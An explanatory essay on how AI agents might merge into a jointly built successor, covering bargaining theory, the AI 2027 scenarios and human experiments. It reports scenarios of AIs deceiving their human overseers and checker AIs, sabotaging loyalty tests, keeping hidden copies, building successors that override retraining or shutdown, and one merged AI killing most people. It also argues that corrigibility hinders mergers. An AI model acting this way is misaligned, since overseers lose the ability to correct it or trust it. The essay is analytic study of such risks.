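In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai began by comparing two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the new company must constantly work to keep its managers and staff serving the owners' interests rather than their own.

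Dai suggested that AIs could merge by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, which are formulas that score each outcome by how much an agent wants it. They would then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each AI would need to check the new one only during construction, so the burden would not be permanent. Dai thought that any society of AIs might therefore choose to merge into a single agent.

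In *The Hour I First Believed*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) called this kind of deal a value handshake. In his example, an AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and an AI from the Andromeda galaxy wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they can replace themselves with one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Neither then risks losing everything or has to spend resources on weapons. They also avoid the danger that the loser would wreck the galaxy to thwart its conqueror.

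The AIs could instead divide the universe between them, but Alexander argues that a merged AI would use it better. Suppose one region could yield 2 tonnes of paperclips or 1 tonne of thumbtacks, and another could yield 1 tonne of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks. If the AIs split each region in half, each gets 1.5 tonnes of what it wants. A single AI that wants both products can make paperclips in the first region and thumbtacks in the second, producing 2 tonnes of each. Separate owners could get the same result by swapping land, but only if they trusted each other to complete the swap.

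Alexander also argues that a merged AI presents a united front to outsiders. This matters because, in Chadefaux's model, an agent that gives up power to satisfy one rival becomes weaker against all the others. In a merger, the power stays inside the new agent. But if two of three equally strong agents merge, the third faces an opponent twice as strong as itself, so it has a reason to attack before they finish.

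### The procedure

In a merger, the agents exchange proposals until they agree on a design for their successor. They build it together, each watching to make sure it follows the design. Then they transfer all their resources to it and shut down.

In the two-round example, the successor could carry out the original deal by using the whole first prize and 0.6 of the second for A's goals, and the rest for B's. A's goals get 1.6 and B's get 0.4, each 0.1 more than if the agents had fought. B no longer exists to fight for more in round 2, and the successor already controls the whole prize, so it has nobody to fight.

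Merging works only if the agents care about what happens to the prizes and not much about who owns them or about their own survival. Suppose a fight destroys the loser and each agent values its own survival at 0.2. Because one agent survives a fight but neither survives a merger, survival adds 0.2 to the agents' combined expected value from fighting. This cancels the whole 0.2 surplus from merging. Agents that valued their survival any more highly would do better to fight.

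A small game models the procedure. Two players face the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before they play, each sends the text of a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each different text it receives. Each player can then hand its resources to a machine, which makes that player's moves from then on, or keep its resources and make its own moves.

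Suppose both players send the same program, which cooperates if both have handed over their resources to it and defects otherwise. If both do, the machine cooperates for them and each gets 2. A player who keeps its resources or sends a different program faces a machine that defects, so it gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing its plan, so merging is an equilibrium.

In such games, merging can support the same outcomes as programs that read each other's source code, and it makes some of them easier to reach. A single machine can run a lottery for both players by tossing a coin, as long as both trust its source of randomness. Cleve proved that two distrustful parties cannot run this kind of lottery perfectly fairly by exchanging messages. Merging also removes the risk that one garbled message could make a program treat a cooperative opponent as a defector.

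The game's weak point is its reliance on a construction service that both players trust to build exactly what they asked for. Real agents would have to build the successor themselves while a rival watched.

### Agreeing on a design

Dai assumed that each agent has a utility function to put into the average. But many AI agents are neural networks, and any goals they have may be spread over a huge number of parameters. If an agent's goals are mixed in with its skills and habits, it may have no well-defined utility function to contribute.

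*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes an AI with this problem. Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, wants its successor to share its goals, but it has many conflicting drives and can't tell which of them are its real goals. It leaves most of this unresolved and gives the successor the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. This solution depends on Agent-4 still being there to decide what it wants. Two agents that are about to shut down can't postpone the question like this. They could ask the successor to work out what each of them would have wanted, but they would have to trust its interpretation.

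Agents may not need an explicit formula, however. If each agent's network contains a part that scores outcomes, they could train the successor to maximise a weighted average of the two scores, though they would have to look inside the networks to make sure the two scales were comparable. They could also negotiate directly over what the successor should do in various situations, much as political parties can write a constitution without a complete theory of what any of them wants.

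Agents that improve themselves may also make their goals more explicit over time, because clear goals are easier to protect from tampering and to bargain over. In the scenario, Agent-4 eventually learns to understand its own network and rewrites much of it as readable code. This would help later agents more than early ones, but A has to decide in round 1.

A rough description of an agent's goals may not be enough to make merging worthwhile. If the design captures only 90 percent of what A cares about, the 1.6 A was going to receive is worth 1.44 to it, less than the 1.5 it expects from fighting. A needs the design to capture at least 94 percent of its goals, while B needs only 75 percent because it has less to lose by merging.

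Even with perfectly clear goals, the agents still have to bargain over the weights, the numbers that set how much the successor cares about each maker's goals. Any total for A between 1.5 and 1.7 leaves both agents at least as well off as fighting. A merger removes only the risk that one of them will break the agreement later, so they still have to agree on a point in that range.

Alexander's AIs also agree on their odds of winning. If A and B each overrated their own chances by enough, no successor design or ordinary division would satisfy both.

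A merger could help when such disagreements come from private information. Under Dai's proposal, the successor receives the agents' information as well as their assets, so B could tell the successor about a flaw in A's security without telling A. The successor could then raise B's weight if the flaw was real. But the agents would have to shut down before learning their weights and trust the successor to judge the evidence fairly.

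### Checking what the successor wants

Dai thought that checking a new AI during its construction would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. There are good reasons to agree, since the builders can choose a design that both find easy to read, inspect the training data and watch every step. Both can also contribute to the random numbers used in training, to guard against backdoors.

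An existing AI is harder to check because it has a history and an owner. In *AI 2027*, American negotiators tell China that its leading AI, DeepCent-2, is probably disloyal to its makers, and they offer to prove it if they can examine the model's parameters. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run tests designed by an American AI on their own machines. The results indicate that DeepCent-2 is loyal. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no progress.

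But a successor is easy to check because it is built in the open, and agents can do that without merging. B could prove what code it runs by rebuilding itself from scratch while A watches. Merging adds a change of motive. A rebuilt B would still gain by breaking its promise in round 2, so A would have to be sure that B could never find a way around it, whereas a successor with the right goals has no reason to look for one.

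Watching the construction may not be enough to establish what those goals are. According to an appendix to the scenario, nobody can design such a compromise AI today, but it will be easy once people know how to align superintelligent AIs (AIs far more capable than humans), because anyone who can make an AI follow a set of principles can also make it follow a treaty. That is plausible, but it assumes that someone has already solved alignment, which is the hardest part. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three highly capable AIs design a successor together and are still not entirely confident that it has the goals they intended.

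The agents may also differ in skill. In the first scenario, Agent-4 builds its successor while weaker AIs check its work. They can read most of its research but understand only some of it. They flag some of its lies, but Agent-4 tells its human overseers that the research is too complicated for them to understand. The humans believe that the new AI will follow their principles, but it will serve Agent-4. A rising agent could deceive its partner in the same way, so the agents should build their successor before either is far ahead.

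The agents need a very reliable successor. Suppose there is a chance *q* that it serves neither agent's goals. A accepts the merger only if 1.6 × (1 − *q*) is at least 1.5, so *q* can be no more than about 6 percent. Under the same deal written in readable code, A could tolerate a 20 percent chance that B would break it, because A would still have the first prize, whereas a faulty successor could waste both prizes. Even with the weights that make the merger most tolerant of faults, the agents can accept at most a 10 percent chance of total failure, because that already reduces their expected payoff by 0.2.

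A could reduce its risk by taking the first prize itself and merging just before round 2, so that a faulty successor could waste only the second prize. But if A's chance of winning were still 0.8 at that moment, A would be the one with a reason to break the deal, because it could get 0.7 by fighting for the second prize, more than the 0.6 it had agreed to accept.

### Handing over the resources

Suppose A has 80 of the 100 chips in round 1 and B has 20, and the successor divides whatever it controls 80-20 between their goals. If A hands over its chips first and B keeps its own, the successor uses 16 of A's chips for B's goals. That brings the total used for B's goals to 36 chips instead of 20, and B can still grow.

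The agents can prevent this by making the successor's goals depend on the transfers. Until B's chips arrive, the successor works only for A. If B misses the deadline, the successor attacks on A's behalf. B then expects 0.3 from keeping its chips and 0.4 from handing them over, so it hands them over, and A loses nothing by going first. This works only if the successor can fight as well as A could and the deadline comes before B's power grows. If the deadline fell in round 2, B would be strong enough to ignore it.

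In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, an American AI and a Chinese AI design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between them. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips in stages and at the same pace, starting with the most important ones, so that neither has a chance to attack while the other is weak.

Suppose each country has 100 chips and has replaced 30 of them when one decides to break the treaty. That country controls 70 chips and faces 130, made up of its own 30 replaced chips and the other country's 100. The two sides were equal before the replacement began, so each replaced chip makes breaking the treaty less attractive.

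The margin is smaller when one side is growing. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the chips, and B has 80 of the 100 chips in round 2. If 30 percent of B's chips are running the successor, B still controls 56. It expects 0.56 − 0.1 = 0.46 from breaking the deal, more than the 0.4 it gets by keeping it. To remove that advantage, the successor would need to be running on at least 37.5 percent of B's chips by then, including the ones B has just acquired.

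Replacing hardware also takes time. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, the AIs estimate that making enough of the new chips will take nearly a year. For the first few months, governments have to switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger model. They hope that less than 5 percent of the world's AI computing power is hidden from them. Tamper-resistant devices then let inspectors confirm that servers are not training AI, and the data centres gradually come back online. The early shutdown badly damages the economy, but it prevents a few months of unrestricted progress, which could be enough to upset the balance that the agents had used to set their weights. METR found in 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

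The AIs in this later story keep running, and Consensus-1 only enforces a division of resources between them. This suits agents that value their own survival, and their goals don't have to be mixed. But the original commitment problem lasts until Consensus-1 controls most of the hardware, and two of the three AIs stay ready to attack if the treaty collapses.

### Hidden copies and missing referees

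An agent could also pretend to merge while keeping a copy of itself elsewhere. This may be easier for AI agents than for people, because a program can copy itself to computers all over the world.

Suppose B's hidden copy has a chance *h* of defeating the successor in round 2. If the successor goes on serving B's goals after a failed attack, B expects *h* + 0.4 × (1 − *h*) − 0.1 from attacking. This is more than 0.4 if *h* is above one sixth. The agents can discourage an attack by designing the successor to stop serving B's goals if a copy of B attacks it. B then expects only *h* − 0.1, so it gains by attacking only if *h* is above one half. However, this rule would give a hidden copy of A a reason to stage an attack and make it look like B's.

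*AI 2027* gives two reasons why hidden copies might not matter much. First, once the new AI runs on most of a country's computers, it will search for them. Second, AI research needs so much computing power that a small secret data centre can't keep up with large, known ones. The argument is convincing if power comes mainly from hardware, but less so if a hidden copy could win through a clever idea or by breaking into other people's machines.

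Dai raised a related problem for minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals. A group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party to check that each had done so. As more of them joined, fewer outsiders would be left to check. When only two blocs remained, nobody could act as the third party, so the process might stop there.

Building a successor together is supposed to make a referee unnecessary, because each side checks the work itself. But someone has to supply the site and the machines. If A does, B has to worry about hidden changes to the equipment, and vice versa. Two blocs could leave a small agent outside the merger to act as a referee, but either bloc might overpower or bribe it, as they might the custodian of a bond.

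### Shared goals do not guarantee coordination

A single set of goals does not ensure that all parts of the successor work well together. Suppose two parts run in distant data centres and must both choose the same one of two equally good projects. If they can't communicate in time and each picks at random, they will pick different projects half the time and waste their effort, even though they share the same goals.

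This is an easier problem than the one A and B started with, because neither data centre gains by misleading the other. It becomes harder if the successor's copies learn from different experiences and their goals diverge. One copy might then gain power faster than the rest and have a reason to ignore the original agreement, which would recreate the commitment problem inside the successor. The successor would also have to keep devoting resources to making its copies comply, which Dai hoped AIs could avoid by merging.

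*AI 2027* assumes that hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 can work together with far less internal conflict than any human organisation, and that individual copies don't mind being shut down. That may be realistic for identical copies that share a memory, but internal conflict would be harder to avoid in a successor that has to serve two very different sets of goals for a long time.

### What merging would mean for humans

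The economist Robin Hanson compared humans in a world of much more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. The humans would have few skills to offer, so they would mainly need the robots to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". If robots used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings. Hanson therefore wanted today's legal institutions to survive into the age of AI.

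Dai replied to this argument in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, saying that AIs that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans probably could not rely on those laws for protection. The reply is strongest if nearly all AIs merge. If merging stops at two blocs, they will still need some rules between them, but those rules would not have to protect anyone too weak to threaten either bloc.

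In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs propose to end an arms race by letting a new AI, also called Consensus-1, replace them both. International monitors watch as the United States replaces the old AI on its chips. Officials believe Consensus-1 will want both nations to flourish, but it combines the goals of two AIs that don't care about humans, and it has no rival to restrain it. It kills almost everyone in 2030. A story can't show how likely this is, but it illustrates a weakness in the plan. The monitors could confirm which AI was running on the chips, but only the AIs that had designed it understood what it wanted.

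Humans do better in the later scenario because one of the three AIs is on their side. That AI would probably have won a war, but it secures only a quarter of the resources in space for the United States and its allies. The other two AIs know that it wants to avoid deaths and dislikes gambling, so they demand more than their strength would justify. An AI that shares human values may often have this disadvantage in bargaining. Human values may also be harder to write into a successor than a simple goal such as making paperclips, which would give AIs with simple goals an advantage in any merger.

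Dai's 2019 post also points out a conflict between merging and human control. Some safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning here that humans can shut down or change an AI and any successors it creates. A corrigible AI apparently could not merge with one that was not corrigible or that answered to different people. If B's developers could rewrite the successor, A would be handing its resources to them.

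The AI Futures Project gives an example of the danger to A. When a Chinese company obtains a stolen copy of Agent-4, that copy and the company's own AI secretly combine into one organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies, so that neither can betray the other. Later that month, the company's staff begin to fear sabotage and freeze every copy derived from Agent-4. In the treaty version of the first scenario, Consensus-1 avoids this because its duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. Developers who keep an off switch may therefore shut their AI out of valuable mergers, which gives them a competitive reason to give up the switch.

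## Theory: how a merged successor would weigh its makers' goals

Under Dai's proposal, the successor that A and B build would maximise

w_A U_A + w_B U_B

where U_A and U_B are the two makers' utility functions and the weights w_A and w_B add up to 1. The makers could invent many other formulas, but a theorem from welfare economics rules out most of them.

### Why a weighted sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group whose members all choose between gambles by maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. He assumed that someone who chooses for the group also maximises expected utility, and is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that this person must be maximising a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus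 a constant. According to Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, the weights cannot be negative if the chooser never opposes a preference that all members share. They are all positive if the chooser also prefers any option that at least one member prefers and no member opposes.

Harsanyi used the theorem to defend utilitarianism. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to a proposed AI that would act for all of humanity, and argues that an AI with any other kind of goal could make a choice that everyone dislikes. Such a choice by a merged successor would waste part of what A and B merged to save.

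*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses a geometric argument for a closely related result. Each plan the successor could follow is a point on a graph, with A's expected payoff on one axis and B's on the other. The successor can choose between plans at random, so every point on a straight line between two available points is also available, which makes the set of points convex. If a plan is on the outer edge, where neither maker can gain unless the other loses, then a straight line can be drawn through its point with the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the plan is best.

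None of this determines which weights the makers should choose. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that Harsanyi's weights may depend on the particular utility functions in the sum. Mongin answered by proving that if a rule covers all possible utility functions, and compares any two options using only the members' utilities for those two, its weights must stay the same whatever the members' utility functions are. Those weights could still favour one member heavily.

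Utility functions also have no natural scale. If A multiplies all its scores by ten, it makes the same choices, but its goals count for ten times as much in the sum. The makers therefore have to agree on a common scale as well as the weights, and a maker that reports its own scores has a reason to inflate them.

### Weights and shares

Alexander's rule sets each AI's part of the mix equal to its chance of victory, so odds of 60 to 40 lead to a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Using 0.6 and 0.4 as the weights in the weighted sum may not produce that mix. Suppose a tonne of metal makes either a tonne of paperclips or a tonne of thumbtacks, and each AI cares only about how many tonnes of its own product it gets. The successor scores 0.6 for a tonne of paperclips and 0.4 for a tonne of thumbtacks, so it makes only paperclips. If a new process then doubles the thumbtacks it can make from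 each tonne of metal, the successor scores 0.8 for each tonne of metal made into thumbtacks and switches entirely to thumbtacks.

A and B have the same difficulty. Their payoffs add up to 2 however they divide the two prizes, so the outer edge of the set of possible payoffs is a straight line. If A's weight is above one half, the successor gives A everything. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all divisions. No pair of weights makes it prefer 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B to every other division.

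A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* gave a starker case. One agent wants at least 90 percent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants the same for staples, and each has a 30 percent chance of winning if they fight. A successor that is sure to make paperclips leaves the staple agent worse off than fighting. A successor that chose between the two goals by tossing a fair coin would give each agent a 50 percent chance. But the weighted score of the coin toss is the average of the scores for the two certain outcomes, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.

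The makers can solve this by using the toss to choose the successor's goals instead of including it in them. With probability 0.8 the successor works only for A, and otherwise it works only for B, which gives expected totals of 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The commenter found this unsatisfying because the makers have to pick the lottery themselves and the successor never holds their joint preferences. A and B might not mind that, but they would have to time the toss carefully. If they tossed the coin before handing over their resources, the loser could still fight. If either could predict the result from the successor's design, it would stop the construction once it learned that it would lose.

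As another remedy, Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly to curve the edge of the set. A larger adjustment would have the successor maximise the weighted sum of the logarithms of the two shares. Each extra unit would then count for less the more a maker already has, and the successor would divide a prize in exact proportion to the weights. In the calculations that follow, a weight of 0.8 for A means that A's goals get 0.8 of whatever the successor controls.

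### Why the date of the merger matters

In round 1, both makers accept a merger that gives A between 1.5 and 1.7 out of a total of 2, so A's weight must be between 0.75 and 0.85. A's chance of winning, 0.8, is the midpoint of that range.

More generally, let V be the value at stake, p A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B what each side would lose in a fight. Both makers prefer merging to fighting if A's total is between

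pV − c_A and pV + c_B

Alexander's rule gives A a total of pV, which is always inside this range. It divides the surplus equally only if both sides would lose the same amount in a fight. If A would lose 0.3 and B 0.1, the range would be 1.3 to 1.7, and an equal division of the surplus would give A 1.5 instead of 1.6. The maker with less to lose, here B, can therefore hold out for more than Alexander's rule would give it.

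If the makers wait until round 2, only one prize is left, and A has a 0.2 chance of winning it. The acceptable range for A's weight is then 0.1 to 0.3. The table assumes that weights follow the odds on the day of the merger, and that A takes the whole first prize if the merger happens in round 2.

| What happens | A's total | B's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They merge in round 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| They merge in round 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
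| They fight in round 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The declining agent, A, wants to merge now, and the rising agent, B, prefers to wait. B agrees to an early merger only because A would rather attack than wait, and an attack would leave B with 0.3.

This threat may no longer be believable if a fight would do more damage. If each side would lose 0.5, attacking in round 1 is worth only 1.1 to A, less than the 1.2 it can get by waiting. B can then safely refuse to merge early unless the successor gives it at least the 0.8 it would get in round 2. This limits A's weight to 0.6, even though its chance of winning is still 0.8. Alexander's rule therefore works when the alternative to merging is a fight, but gives the declining agent more than the rising one will accept when the alternative is a peaceful delay.

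Averaging A's two chances of winning, to take account of B's future strength, would give A too little to keep it from attacking, as it did with fixed shares. B might argue in round 1 for counting that strength, but in this model a fight in round 1 decides who gets both prizes, so B's future strength is worth nothing if it loses. B's argument would be stronger if the loser of an early war could recover and fight again.

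### Makers with different beliefs

These calculations assume that A and B agree on all the probabilities. Critch studied what happens when they don't. In his model, two players build a machine that will make a series of observations and act after each one. Each player has its own goals and its own beliefs about how the world works. They know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account, so neither wants to revise its own any further. They look for a Pareto optimal plan, meaning one where no alternative would be better for one player without being worse for the other, when each player judges by its own beliefs.

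Critch shows with a small example that fixed weights can fail this test. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice is 90 percent sure it will look red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

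A robot with fixed weights won't do this. It gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below one third, and cuts the cake in half in between, whatever the colour. Critch also checked the borderline weights, where the robot is indifferent between two options, and found that letting the colour break the tie does not help.

The better plan is a bet on what the robot will see. Critch proved that a Pareto optimal machine must settle bets like this at every step. It judges how well an action serves each player by that player's own beliefs, and it multiplies each player's weight by the probability that the player gave to what the machine has observed. If P_A and P_B are those probabilities, A's new weight is

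w_A P_A / (w_A P_A + w_B P_B)

Suppose the weights start out equal, and the machine observes something to which A gave a probability of 0.8 and B gave 0.4. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for B, so the new weights are two thirds and one third. If both players had given the same probability, the weights would not have changed. Players who agree about everything the machine might see therefore keep their original weights, and in this special case Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

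The formula is the same as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, and Critch's proof shows why. He imagines a single decision-maker that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one, A's beliefs are true and only A's goals count, and in the other the same holds for B. The initial weights are the decision-maker's starting probabilities for the two worlds. A plan that is best for this decision-maker is also Pareto optimal for the players, and as evidence comes in, the decision-maker gives more weight to the world in which that evidence was more likely.

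### Disagreement about who will rise

Suppose A and B merge in round 1 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but disagree about whether B's new training methods would have made B much stronger by round 2. A thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the methods work, and B thinks the chance is 0.8. The successor tries them before it divides the second prize. A's weight falls to two thirds if they work and rises to about 0.92 if they fail.

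Both makers like this arrangement because each, by its own estimate, expects more weight on average. A expects 0.82, up from 0.8, and B expects 0.28, up from 0.2. The bet also avoids the commitment problem, because the maker that turns out to be wrong has already shut down and can't back out.

B's weight rises when its methods succeed, as it would under an indexed share, but the successor is rewarding B for predicting that success more accurately than A did, not for being stronger. If A had given B's methods a 0.8 chance of success and B had given them only 0.4, their success would have raised A's weight to 0.89.

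A maker with poor predictions can lose almost all its weight, and an overconfident one may not realise how much it is giving up. If B's beliefs make each of ten observations in a row twice as likely as A's do, A's weight falls from 0.8 to about 0.004. The makers could prevent this by setting a minimum for each weight, but both would then expect to do worse than under the best available bet, since each believes its own predictions are better.

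The assumption that the makers have already learned from each other is demanding. If B is confident because it has run experiments A has never seen, A should learn from B's confidence instead of betting against it. Critch suggests that A might give up some of its weight in exchange for B's information, but he leaves the procedure for such trades to later work.

Dai has suggested that AIs might avoid shifting weights by using decision procedures that stay the same when agents merge. His candidate was updateless decision theory, under which an agent judges complete plans by its initial beliefs and never revises those beliefs as it learns. He said he had not thought about it much, and he set aside agents' uncertainty about mathematical facts they haven't yet worked out.

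One way to make sense of the suggestion is to treat beliefs as a kind of preference. An agent that thinks red is nine times as likely as green makes the same choices as one that thinks the two are equally likely but cares nine times as much about what happens if the cake looks red. Alice's utilities can therefore be multiplied by 1.8 for red and 0.2 for green, and Bob's the other way round. When the cake looks red, the scores before weighting are 30 × 1.8 = 54 for giving Alice the whole cake and 20 × 1.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 40 for cutting it in half. With equal weights, the robot therefore carries out the same bet as before. On this reading, a maker that predicted badly still ends up with less, even though the weights stay fixed.

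### Fighting over the weights

A successor that maximises A's utility and ignores B's is also Pareto optimal, because B can't gain unless A loses. The makers therefore still have to bargain over the weights, and Critch points out that a maker might exaggerate what it would get without a deal to win a higher weight.

A real weapon might work better than a bluff. Suppose B builds a device that would raise A's loss in a fight from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the odds. Fighting in round 1 is then worth 1.2 to A, and an equal division of the surplus gives A 1.45 instead of 1.6. B gains 0.15, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on the device. If A builds a similar device, an equal division gives A 1.6 again, and neither gains anything from what it spent.

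In principle the makers could save this expense by agreeing on the weights they would have reached if they had built the weapons. But A would have to believe that B could build its device, and the most convincing way for B to prove this is to build it.

A maker can also try to get a higher weight by committing to a demand before the other does. Suppose the obvious compromise is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If A commits to accepting no less than 1.7 and B gives way, A gains 0.1. If B has already committed to accepting no less than 0.4, they fight and A loses 0.1 compared with the compromise. So A expects to gain if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to have committed already. B can reason the same way about demanding 0.5. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, their demands add up to 2.2, more than the 2 available, and they fight.

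In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni lists things that AIs might bargain over, including the contents of a jointly trained successor's model spec (the document that describes how an AI model should behave). He divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, each agent can commit to a complete bargaining program or to a few restrictions on the program it will choose later. It can also spend time preparing, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. The second phase starts once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. The programs then make demands and specify fallback plans in case bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. Otherwise, each carries out its fallback plan, which may be an attack.

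The programs don't have to make a fixed demand. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. Agents can also commit to part of a strategy early and leave the rest for later. For instance, A and B might first bind themselves to treat both makers by the same rules, and then negotiate the numbers.

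An agent might choose not to know what the other has committed to. If A can't yet bind itself to the program it wants, B may rush to commit to a high demand, hoping that A will see it and give way. A can discourage this by closing the channel through which it would learn of B's commitment, because a demand that A never sees can't influence it. But B may do the same, and then neither finds out that their demands are incompatible until it is too late to change them. A needs an agreement before its power declines, so it has less time than B and can't keep its channel closed for long.

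The theory of program equilibrium assumes that each agent's program is a good response to the other's. DiGiovanni drops this assumption because agents may misjudge what others will commit to. He also allows agents to commit at different times, but still assumes that all commitments are fully believable and that neither agent has private information. A and B could therefore fail to agree on weights even if each could read the other's code perfectly.

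### Making disagreement less costly

The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that all of them end up at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents make the same demands as before but arrange for a less damaging outcome if the demands are incompatible, so they don't have to agree on a fair division first.

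In an example from the agenda, two agents are negotiating over a successor's values. One demands 50 percent of the weight, and the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Both keep their demands but add a clause to their programs that applies only if both programs contain it. Under the clause, if bargaining fails, each will try to take over in the ordinary way and neither will use the device. If A demands 1.7 and B demands 0.5, such a clause might lead to a fight worth 1.5 for A and 0.3 for B, where otherwise both would get nothing. They still wouldn't have agreed on the weights, and they would lose 0.2 by fighting.

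They could also save that 0.2 by accepting the result of a simulated war. A would then expect 1.6 and B 0.4, the same as if they had merged with weights equal to their odds. They would have to trust the simulation, and the loser would have to hand over the prize, but a successor that already held the resources could carry out the handover.

An agent can also protect itself from threats by giving its successor a surrogate goal, a new goal that others will threaten instead of what the agent cares about. Suppose B might threaten to wreck A's data centres. A could hand its bargaining to a successor that cares slightly more about preserving a worthless file, and B would then do better to threaten the file. If bargaining fails and B carries out the threat, A loses only the file. The successor has to give in to threats against the file as readily as A would have to threats against the data centres,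 or B will threaten the data centres instead.

The main objection is that agents may demand more when failing to agree does them less harm. With a simulated war to fall back on, A loses nothing by demanding 1.7 instead of 1.6, because it expects 1.6 even if B refuses. If B would have given in to the higher demand, it might be better off without the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers requiring each agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part. A stricter version requires the demands it would have made if it had known about the refusal before setting them. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter version is necessary.

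Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which recreates the original bargaining problem on a smaller scale. The agenda reports that DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents will choose an improvement that leaves each no worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand in full. If A demands 1.7 and B demands 0.5, A is guaranteed at least 1.5 and B at least 0.3. More extreme demands weaken the guarantee, so if A demanded 1.9, B could be sure of only 0.1.

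The proof assumes that the agents commit at the same time and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. It also assumes that they don't expect an opponent who refuses the improvement to bargain harder against those who accept it. The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to find out which of these assumptions are needed.

Some ordinary safety rules could accidentally block these arrangements. If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal when no human is available. The agenda suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach its overseers. A rival would still need to know about that exception before deciding what to threaten.

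## Experiments with people bargaining under shifting power

The theory so far assumes that agents calculate their payoffs exactly and expect each other to do the same, but people are less consistent. Several researchers have paid volunteers to play A and B to find out whether the commitment problem makes people fight and what might stop them.

### How often people fight

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, held the shift in power constant and compared bargaining with and without the commitment problem. Conflict was much more common when the problem was present. Private information, the other obstacle in the bargaining model, made no significant difference once power was shifting. Quek found the same pattern in Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War.

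*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a larger set of tests with 470 students in Nanjing. The game is close to the two-round example. Two players divide 10 tokens in each round. The rising player proposes the division, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens and gives the winner all 20, including any that the players have already divided. The declining player's chance of winning falls from 0.8 in round 1 to 0.3 in round 2.

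Fighting in round 1 is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. Fighting in round 2 is worth only 1 token, so a rising player who has already handed over the first 10 tokens can safely offer nothing more. The declining player can therefore count on at most 10 tokens from peace, which is less than the 11 from fighting in round 1, so theory predicts a fight every time. The students played the game 20 times, and declining players started a fight in round 1 in 56.6 percent of games.

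Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. The last column of the table covers only games in which the rising player offered the whole first prize.

| Version | Students | Predicted outcome | Fights in round 1 | Fights after an offer of all 10 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 80 | Fight | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Declining player starts with a 0.7 chance | 80 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
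| Rising player can make a binding promise | 70 | Peace | 44.3% | – |
| Players exchange messages first | 80 | Fight | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner and role in all 20 games | 80 | Fight | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| A fight costs each player 9 tokens | 40 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| A fight costs each player 1 token | 40 | Fight | 71.8% | 65.2% |

The students seem to have understood the problem. In the baseline, rising players offered all 10 tokens in more than half of the games, but those who reached round 2 offered an average of 0.47 tokens there. Rising players could also announce in round 1 what they planned to offer in round 2, but these announcements were not binding and had no measurable effect on declining players.

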